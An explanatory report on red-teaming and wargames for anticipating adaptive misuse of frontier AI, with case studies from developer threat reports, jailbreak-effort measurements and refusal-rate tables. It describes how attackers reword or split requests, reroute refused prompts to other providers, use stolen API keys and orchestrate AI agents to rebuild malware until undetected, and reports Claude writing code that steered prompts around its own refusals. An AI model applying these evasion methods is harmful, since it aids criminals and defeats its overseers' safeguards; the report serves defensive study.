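# Wargames and Red-Team Tests for Anticipating Adaptive Misuse of Frontier AI

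## What the two methods are and what counts as adaptive misuse

Red-teaming and wargaming are the two main methods developers and governments use to try to anticipate misuse of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A red team acts as an adversary and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A wargame is a scenario played in turns, in which people or AI agents make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences. Misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from harm a system causes on its own. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring or limits on access. Misuse is adaptive when it changes in response to safeguards, bans, new models or the actions of defenders.

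In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user had links to Chinese law enforcement and proposed a six-part plan that included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI infers that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, next to memes that the company's models do not appear to have produced. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the operators probably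 used Chinese models running on their own machines.

The safeguard worked if the only question is whether ChatGPT helped with the plan. But whether the refusal prevented any harm depends on what the user did next, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. A red team told to test only ChatGPT could attack it for a month without learning what users do after a refusal.

### Red-teaming, wargames and tabletop exercises

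People in defence and AI usually mean different things by "red-teaming". In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), the term covers a range of critical-thinking techniques for improving decisions or products, such as playing devil's advocate or running a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. These techniques need not involve attacking anything. The ministry uses a separate term, "red cell", for a team that adopts an adversary's viewpoint and may play the adversary in a wargame, and it warns that people often confuse the two. An AI developer's red team is closer to a red cell, but it acts against a working system, whereas a red cell may only reason about what the enemy would do.

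In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) give a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. They add that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of such tests, or on the criteria for assessing them. They want AI developers to return to the wider sense of the term, in which a red team questions a design from its inception, and this may be good advice. By their account, though, most current practice concentrates on the weaknesses of individual models, so the narrow sense, attacking a system as an adversary would, fits most of what developers call red teaming.

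This report uses "single-run red-teaming", which is not a standard term, to mean one red-team campaign against one fixed version of a system whose defenders do not respond. During the campaign, an attacker, human or automated, may try thousands of prompts and use what they learn from each refusal to write a better one, but nobody retrains the model, tightens the filter or closes the attacker's account.

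Wargamers also disagree over definitions, though less widely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that no single definition is generally accepted. It sets aside a NATO definition, roughly the simulation of a military operation using rules, data and procedures, because that definition leaves out players' decisions. It prefers one in which players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions in turn. The naval analyst Peter Perla gave a similar definition in 1990, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, which also requires players to represent opposing sides. NATO's own wargaming handbook names three key elements: players' decisions, friction introduced by the game's mechanics, and feedback to players on the results of their decisions. Feedback matters most for adaptive misuse, because players who never learn the results of their choices have nothing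 to adapt to.

In a game about AI misuse, the sides might be a fraud ring, the developer whose model it uses, a rival developer and a regulator. Players may choose from an option menu, which is a fixed list of actions, or make free-form moves in their own words. Adjudication is the procedure that decides whether a move or an attack succeeds and what follows from it. Computer code or a human umpire can do this, and the Naval Postgraduate School notes that the rules of a seminar game may be loose enough to leave much to the umpire's common sense. Red-teaming also needs adjudication, since someone must judge whether an answer would really have helped a criminal, but the answer itself comes from the system being tested.

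A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants respond to a scenario, often without a live opponent. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a meeting to validate an organisation's IT plan. A facilitator presents an emergency and asks questions, and the people with roles in the plan talk through who would do what. Some writers treat tabletop exercises as a form of wargame, but *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, lists tabletop exercises and games as separate kinds of discussion-based exercise, alongside seminars and workshops. The distinction is useful for studying misuse because discussing how to respond to an attacker is a different task from facing an attacker who knows that response.

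### The common military origin

Both methods descend from Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), a map exercise for Prussian officers that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in the early nineteenth century. Majumdar and colleagues say the army adopted it in 1812, while the UK Ministry of Defence says 1824. The later date is better, because the army did not take up the elaborate gaming table that the father presented to the king in 1812. In 1824 the chief of the general staff saw the son's version and recommended it to the whole army. Players gave written orders for their troops to an umpire, who moved the pieces, showed each side only the enemy units it could plausibly see, and worked out the losses with dice.

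Blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy, and later exercises kept the colours. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and the practice spread through cybersecurity. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red team" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

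The blue side, the defenders, became less prominent as red-teaming developed. Some cybersecurity red-team operations still test whether defenders detect an intrusion and respond to it. In AI, however, the usual target became a model, and a model under test does not reorganise its defences between prompts.

### Four kinds of adaptation

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write messages for romance scams, and the developer adds a filter that blocks those messages. The gang can adapt in at least four ways. These categories are provisional, and a capable gang may use all four in the same week.

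The gang can revise its attempt against the same safeguard. It rewords the request, tries another language or presents the message as dialogue for a novel, and keeps whatever gets through. The filter stays the same while the gang learns more about it.

The gang can change its method after the safeguard changes. Suppose the developer notices the trick with the novel and blocks it. Further rewording may no longer work, so the gang writes the messages itself and asks the chatbot only to translate them, which looks much more innocent. This differs from simple revision because the defender has changed the safeguard between attempts, so both the gang's earlier discoveries and the developer's earlier measurements of how well the filter works may be out of date.

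A gang can move to another account, another provider or an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control. A gang that switches to an open-weight model escapes the first developer's filters, and its later activity doesn't appear in that developer's logs.

It can also change its target or goal. It may turn to victims who need less persuading, or drop romance fraud and pose as a law firm that recovers lost money. This change is easy to miss, because a defender who counts romance scams sees the number fall and may record a success.

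Displacement is an attacker's shift to another tool, provider, method or target after one route has become harder. Rewording a prompt to get past an unchanged filter is not displacement, because the attacker is still using the same route. The term also implies that the added difficulty caused the shift, which the evidence often cannot establish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious actors who appeared to use several AI models, including a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Such actors may have moved because a safeguard stopped them, or they may equally have used a mix of tools from the beginning for reasons of price or quality. The Takaichi campaign is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI says the wider programme behind it used locally deployed models such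 as DeepSeek and Qwen, so the refusal may have pushed the user to a substitute or merely sent them back to a model that colleagues already had.

### Three levels at which a failure can lie

When misuse succeeds, the fault may lie with the model, with the deployed system around it, or with the institutions that have to respond. The model fails if it writes the scam message. The deployed system includes the filters, the monitoring and the rules on who gets access. It can fail even when every answer looks harmless, for example if nobody connects fifty accounts that each ask for one innocuous paragraph, or if a banned user registers again the next morning. Institutions can fail even after the developer connects the fifty accounts, if the bank that could stop the payments hears about them a week late or nobody at the developer is responsible for telling the bank.

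Majumdar and colleagues use a micro level, which is the model, and a macro level, which is the system through seven stages from inception to retirement. The macro level includes regulation and social context, but it still focuses on the AI system and the people who build and run it. Banks, social media platforms, police forces and rival developers make their own decisions during a misuse campaign, which is why institutions are given a separate level.

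In the Takaichi case, the model refused to help with the plan, but the wider system still allowed the user to return. This was not simply a failure, because OpenAI learned from the second visit that the campaign had launched. OpenAI eventually banned the account. The measures that affected the campaign itself came from other institutions. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

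### A scale of test designs

Test designs can be roughly ordered by how far each side is allowed to change in response to the other. The last column below lists what could appear in a test of each design, based on how the design is constructed, though it may not appear in every test.

| Test design | What the attacker may change | What the defenders may change | Adaptation that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
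| Fixed prompt set | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Attacker who iterates against a fixed defence (single-run red-teaming) | Wording and tactics, after each answer | Nothing | Revised attempts against the same safeguard |
| Repeated attack-and-repair rounds | Wording and tactics, within and between rounds | The model and its safeguards, between rounds | Revised attempts, and new methods after a safeguard changes |
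| Multi-sided game | Also the account, provider, target and goal | Safeguards, bans, and what they tell other institutions | All four kinds, if the rules allow them |

A fixed prompt set is a scripted adversary, meaning that someone wrote its moves before play began. A responding adversary chooses each move after seeing at least part of what the defender did. The attacker in a single red-team run already fits that definition because it learns from each refusal, but the defender does not respond in turn. Attack-and-repair rounds let defenders respond, though usually the only defender is the developer, working on its own system. A wargame adds other parties and other places for the attacker to go.

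Real tests do not always match their row in the table. A single red-team run includes some movement between accounts if the team is allowed to open new ones. A wargame that gives players few options may leave out switching providers, even when its designers wanted to study it.

Methods lower in the table are better in some respects but not all. Anyone with access to the same version of a model can rerun a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers. A game is harder to repeat because much of its outcome depends on the particular players and the adjudicator. The UK Ministry of Defence lists limited repeatability among the traits of wargaming, along with low set-up costs and a heavy demand on decision-makers' time.

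Tabletop exercises do not fit neatly into one category. Their participants may come from every institution that a wargame would include, but the adversary is often a script run by the facilitator, as fixed as a list of prompts. The exercise becomes a wargame if a live player takes the adversary's role, hears the participants' answers and can act on them, and if the results shape the next turn.

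## How malicious users of AI models have adapted so far

Judging whether a test anticipates adaptive misuse requires knowing what real attackers do after a refusal, a detection or a ban. Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe users they have caught. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These range from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. In some cases, Anthropic's investigators could see what the same people did after a setback.

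All four kinds of adaptation appear in these cases. Attackers repeatedly move between accounts and providers, but hardly any clearly change their target because of a safeguard.

### Rewording requests and splitting up the work

An Iranian actor that Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) used free Claude accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when the actor split the project into small web-development tasks, each harmless by itself, and spread them over later sessions. The refusal rate for open requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards handle an actor who hides the purpose of its requests. The actor was revising its attempts against an unchanged safeguard, and a single-run red team can do the same if it judges the assembled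 product as well as each answer.

Users sometimes got past a refusal by prompting again. A user whom Anthropic links to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but the user prompted again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

One AI developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, worked more methodically. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make the model reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on those that worked. It wanted the reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Much of the harm from unauthorised distillation is commercial, so not everyone would call it misuse, but Anthropic argues that the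 copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI has complained of the practice since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of it in 2026. The distillation cases are good evidence on adaptation because they show several rounds of defence and response. But these attackers are companies with plenty of engineers, and a fraud gang may be slower or less thorough.

### Changing methods when defences change

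GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage actor whose activity, according to Anthropic, matches public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if any did, modified and rebuilt it until none did. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

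This case combines two kinds of adaptation. Within each cycle, the agents revise their work against a fixed set of detections. When a security company adds a detection, the cycle starts again and the attacker changes its method in response. That safeguard belongs to the security company, which may never learn that an AI model did the rebuilding. A red team that attacks only the model would test whether Claude will alter the program, but not how quickly the attacker recovers from each new detection.

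In an earlier case, a person directed more of this work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the first attempts to avoid detection failed, Claude Code supplied others. GTG-20006 made that kind of troubleshooting a standing process that ran after every detection. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, but it says only that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". That qualification matters because the company gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how long security companies needed to catch the new version.

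Distillation has produced a similar contest between attackers and model developers. Anthropic stopped showing users Claude's raw reasoning and gave them a coded reference to it instead. Two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, found a way to turn the reference back into the reasoning, and Anthropic is now adding defences against that. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI tested its own safeguards with automated attacks from six models, adjusting the attacks to the target's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but it doesn't show how long a determined company would need to find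 a different method.

### Moving to another account or provider

In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers and had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

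Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again under new identities. It then changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a pre-release check that failed if a prompt Claude normally rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Still, this is a clear case of displacement, since the operator built the rerouting to get around refusals. The rerouting would also make Anthropic's figures look better, because prompts that never reach Claude aren't counted as blocked requests.

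The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then turned to another American developer's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic observed that they chose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker. Alibaba had prepared for a ban, and when Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

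An attacker who is blocked and finds another route may still get much less from it. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such requests, so all of the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, though the company is judging its own safeguards.

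Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, changed accounts in another way. They stole victims' API keys, the credentials that let software use a model and charge the owner for it, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys can be resold, let the thief use a model at someone else's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. Any of these would be reason enough to use them, and Anthropic doesn't report that a ban or a refusal drove the affiliates to do so, so there is no good evidence of displacement. Defenders have a problem either way, because closing the key owner's account cuts off a legitimate customer too. A French-speaking hacktivist ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with their owners'.

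Other actors use several providers at once. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, while one model from outside Anthropic suggested replies for its human workers and another made profile pictures. Such an actor already has a replacement if one provider bans it, though that alone doesn't show that it would switch.

Providers expect banned users to return. When OpenAI banned accounts behind a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic also expected the return of an operator in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and it built detections for the operator's habits. In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about actors returning to its platform led Anthropic to someone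 who was using Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets meant to look spontaneous. The tip suggests that the same people were active on both services, but not that they moved to Claude because OpenAI banned them.

### Changing the target or the goal

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used to break into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms, but then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic does not say that the earlier targets had become harder to break into. The criminal may have decided that AI companies held something more valuable.

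In a smaller case, an actor came closer to changing goals under pressure. The actor, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who produced propaganda for a local radio station, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the actor switched to claims from anonymous sources. The request no longer included names, which had been its most dangerous element, though one could still call this rewording.

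A model provider is badly placed to notice such changes, because a ban removes most of what it could see.

The table sorts the cases by kind of adaptation. The last column shows whether each change was a response to a defence or may have had other causes.

| Actor | What the actor did | Kind of adaptation | Did a defence prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-30006 | Split malware work into harmless-looking tasks | Revised attempt | Probably |
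| User linked to a police academy | Prompted again after a refusal | Revised attempt | Yes |
| Unnamed AI developer | Tried over 12,000 requests and reused the successes | Revised attempt | Yes |
| GTG-2002 | Tried other ways to avoid detection | Revised attempt | Yes |
| GTG-20006 | Rebuilt malware after each detection | Revised attempt and new method | Yes |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden | New method | Yes |
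| Biology platform | Rerouted prompts and returned under new identities | Move to other accounts and providers | Yes |
| Zhipu | Left Fable for less protected models | Move to another model and provider | Yes |
| Alibaba | Switched to a second pool of accounts | Move to other accounts | Yes |
| Bird flu researcher | Worked only on weaker Claude models | Move to another model | Probably |
| Bangladeshi operator | Rotated through 29 accounts | Move to other accounts | Partly, to avoid detection and usage limits |
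| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Used victims' API keys | Move to other accounts | Not shown |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Rotated stolen API keys | Move to other accounts | Not shown |
| Kenyan operator | Probably used ChatGPT and Claude | Possibly a move to another provider | Not shown |
| Dating-app studio | Gave several providers' models separate jobs | None shown | Not shown |
| GTG-50020 | Turned from hotels to AI companies | New target | Not shown |
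| Propagandist in the Central African Republic | Dropped the names of supposed militants | New goal, or a revised attempt | Yes |

### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases can show that an adaptation is possible, but not how common it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only banned accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what cyberattackers do, which groups techniques under broader tactics such as gaining access or stealing data. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

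They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model helped with the harm requested, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Because the components are added rather than multiplied, someone who builds working malware can score well above zero even if investigators find no victim. The score ranks cases for attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

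The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, but the type of work changed slightly. Developing attack tools and other capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The last two usually mean that the attacker has already got in. Guru and colleagues therefore see a subtle shift from preparation towards live operations, though preparation still dominated. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, but their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

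The study compares accounts from two periods rather than following individual attackers as they adapt. The second group might contain bolder people, or the same sort of people with a better tool. Since the risk score includes the model's contribution, it could rise when Claude becomes more capable even if users ask for the same things. The researchers accept that better detection may also explain part of the increase. The techniques changed too, which is some evidence that behaviour changed, but they changed much less than the risk scores did.

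### Why a count of techniques missed the most dangerous actor

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that had broken into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but its record in the catalogue looked ordinary, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30 techniques. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between risk score and breadth of techniques was only 0.27.

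A count of the techniques an actor used leaves out how the actor combined them and who made the decisions. A low-risk user might ask Claude about thirty techniques over several weeks and carry out none of them. GTG-1002 built software around Claude Code that let Claude carry out the stages of an attack in sequence and choose each next step based on what it had found, with little human involvement. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of automation, so the count doesn't include the most important feature of the campaign.

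The explanation is plausible, although it relies heavily on one campaign and on a score that Anthropic devised. It also gives testers a reason to look beyond lists of techniques, because a red team could check a model's answer on each of the 30 techniques and still learn little about what happens when an agent combines them. GTG-1002 does not fit any of the four kinds of adaptation, because orchestration describes how the group worked, not how it responded to a defender. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that freely available software reproduced much of the group's setup, and that other attackers, from state services to lone individuals, were working in the same way.

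### How far the threat reports can be trusted

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes are not typical misuse, and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. This is sensible for warning other defenders, but readers cannot infer how common an adaptation is from the number of case studies. The sample of 832 accounts has a similar but milder bias, since accounts with detailed records may belong to heavier or more persistent users.

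Providers can also report only the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Some cases are found partly through chance or the user's carelessness. Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude which institutions they worked for. More careful users may never be recorded, and neither may those who switched permanently to an open-weight model after one refusal. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse cases involved Claude's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, or Anthropic may not have caught the attackers who used those models.

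AI companies see only part of an operation, even after they detect it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but left the system running. OpenAI faces the same limit with influence operations. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) reports that a Russian operation banned in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and that OpenAI's models had not produced all of the material the operation placed in the media.

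Those internal reports are a doubtful source. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for without having been involved. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. In February 2026, OpenAI had also been unable to verify the earnings that Cambodian scammers typed into ChatGPT.

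Outside sources confirm parts of the record. Microsoft published its own account of how GTG-20006 stole data from hotel guests, although Anthropic cites no outside evidence for the automatic rebuilding of malware. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that three US agencies made distillation accusations similar to Anthropic's against Chinese AI companies in the same week. This outside support is useful because Anthropic is accusing its own competitors.

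Trends are harder to establish than single cases. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation alone, according to OKdiario, which gives no count of the attempts OpenAI missed. A rise in that number next year could mean more attackers or better detection. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe banned users who came back, but calculating a return rate would require knowing how many did not. A banned user who is not seen again may have stopped, moved to a rival or opened a new account that nobody has noticed.

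## What a single red-team run tests and what it holds fixed

A red-team run can supply evidence before a model has any users, because the developer recruits the attackers and can record everything they try. Threat reports, by contrast, describe attackers whom a developer has already caught. But in a red-team run the developer also chooses who the attackers are, what they are trying to do and how long they can spend on it, and those choices determine how much one can learn from the result about later misuse.

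### The steps of a run

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that a red team should settle before, during and after a run. OpenAI answered many of them in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for its cyber capabilities, so the company had strong reasons to test the model's safeguards hard.

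A run starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what harm they could do with the AI's help. The cyber threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It also covers users who combine harmless-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. For biology, OpenAI focuses mainly on a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. It worries less there about a single harmful answer, because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help at many stages.

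Feffer and colleagues studied six red-team exercises, all on models from 2023 or earlier, and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. The organisers hoped that a broad aim would produce varied attacks, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

The developer then fixes the version to be tested and decides whether to include the safeguards around the model. OpenAI ran its standard jailbreak tests on Astra alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should prevent.) Such a test measures one layer of protection and overstates how easily an ordinary user could get the same answer. In some products, the safeguards also change which model answers.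 According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, when classifiers detect a cyber request, the less capable Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5, so a user who gets an answer may not get Fable 5's full ability.

Testers' access can put them in a better position than real attackers. The outside firms that attacked Astra used a special interface that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's own team could also see the internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If well-informed testers fail to break a safeguard, that is better evidence that it works than the same failure by people using the public product. But the hours testers need to succeed don't directly indicate how long a criminal who sees only a refusal would need.

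The budget may be a number of hours, attempts or computer chips. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. That estimate covers only the computing that ran Astra, not the models that attacked it. A small budget can hide a weakness, because a run that stops after an hour will not find an attack that takes six. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023, reports that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured capability. AISI was studying what agents can do, but the same caution applies to tests of how well safeguards hold.

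The attackers in the six exercises were hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at public events, or other language models. Experts usually had more time, while the crowds concentrated on easy targets and may have left harder risks untested. Automated attackers can work on a scale that no human team could match. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) points out in its account of that year's DEF CON that software can't determine what should count as a failure.

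The organisers of a red-teaming contest at that conference had to define a flaw themselves, because no standard definition existed. They counted any serious departure from the model card, the document that describes how the model should behave. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, entrants had to show that their prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer. A team of human judges spent the whole weekend checking the entries. The statistical requirement is sensible for rude or biased answers, but it would be too lenient for instructions that are dangerous even if they appear only once.

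OpenAI graded attacks on Astra's cyber safeguards first by how much forbidden help they unlocked, then by how much of its skill the model kept. The second measure matters because an attack may get past the safeguards but leave the model's answers too poor to be useful. Graders measured the remaining skill with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. In large runs the grader is often another AI model, which can make mistakes.

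Finally, the team reports its findings, usually to the developer first and in full. The public tends to get much less. In three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, nobody published any examples of the harmful behaviour, although one developer released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. Secrecy is reasonable because criminals could also use a working jailbreak, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

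### Success rates and hours of effort

Most runs produce a success rate, an estimate of effort, or both. The success rate is the share of attempts that obtained forbidden help, though developers often publish the share that the model refused instead. Effort is the time, money or computing power attackers needed to break the safeguard. A success rate is useful when software sends thousands of prompts, but it is less informative when an expert fails for hours and then finds one attack that works every time.

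AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, so the attacker does not have to start again with each question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long it took to find one for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. By the time the report was published, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

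*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement, calls the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is a generous reading of two measurements, because the expert broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, whereas the later system required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, which accounts for part of the 40-fold difference. The seven hours also measure only the first attacker's work. If someone leaked the new jailbreak and the developer failed to fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes.

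The figure also doesn't apply to misuse in general, because biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Recent models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A fraud gang may face a safeguard nearer the bottom of these ranges, even on a model with excellent protection against bioterrorists.

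Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", but he believes the progress is real, and he is probably right. Inventing a new attack takes skill that most people lack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did. Even a safeguard that eventually breaks can be worth having. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

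According to the same report, more capable models are not necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes the gains mostly to the money and work that developers put into safeguards. A more capable model could therefore resist attack less well than its predecessor if its developer put less into safeguards.

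Attackers also improve. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the twelve published defences they tried, many of which had looked almost unbreakable in their designers' own tests. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation can reduce the human hours needed to break a safeguard even if the safeguard hasn't changed, so hours measured in different years aren't strictly comparable.

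### Results from 2026

AISI's next public result of this kind concerned cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same test, reports that finding the jailbreak took about six hours. If so, OpenAI's cyber safeguards had become roughly as hard to break as the best biological safeguards of the previous year, although two searches in different fields are weak evidence of a trend.

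The table compares several results OpenAI has since published for Astra with those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cyber figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card.

| Test | What the testers attacked or questioned | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, high-risk biology | Model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
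| Fixed jailbreak prompts, severe biological risk | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Model's own refusals | 59% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Part of the jump from 5.8% to 97.3% comes from how the prompts were made. Other AI models wrote them specifically to get past earlier GPT models, and prompts chosen because they defeat one model will usually do worse against another, even if the second is no stronger overall. Astra's score is still high in absolute terms. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

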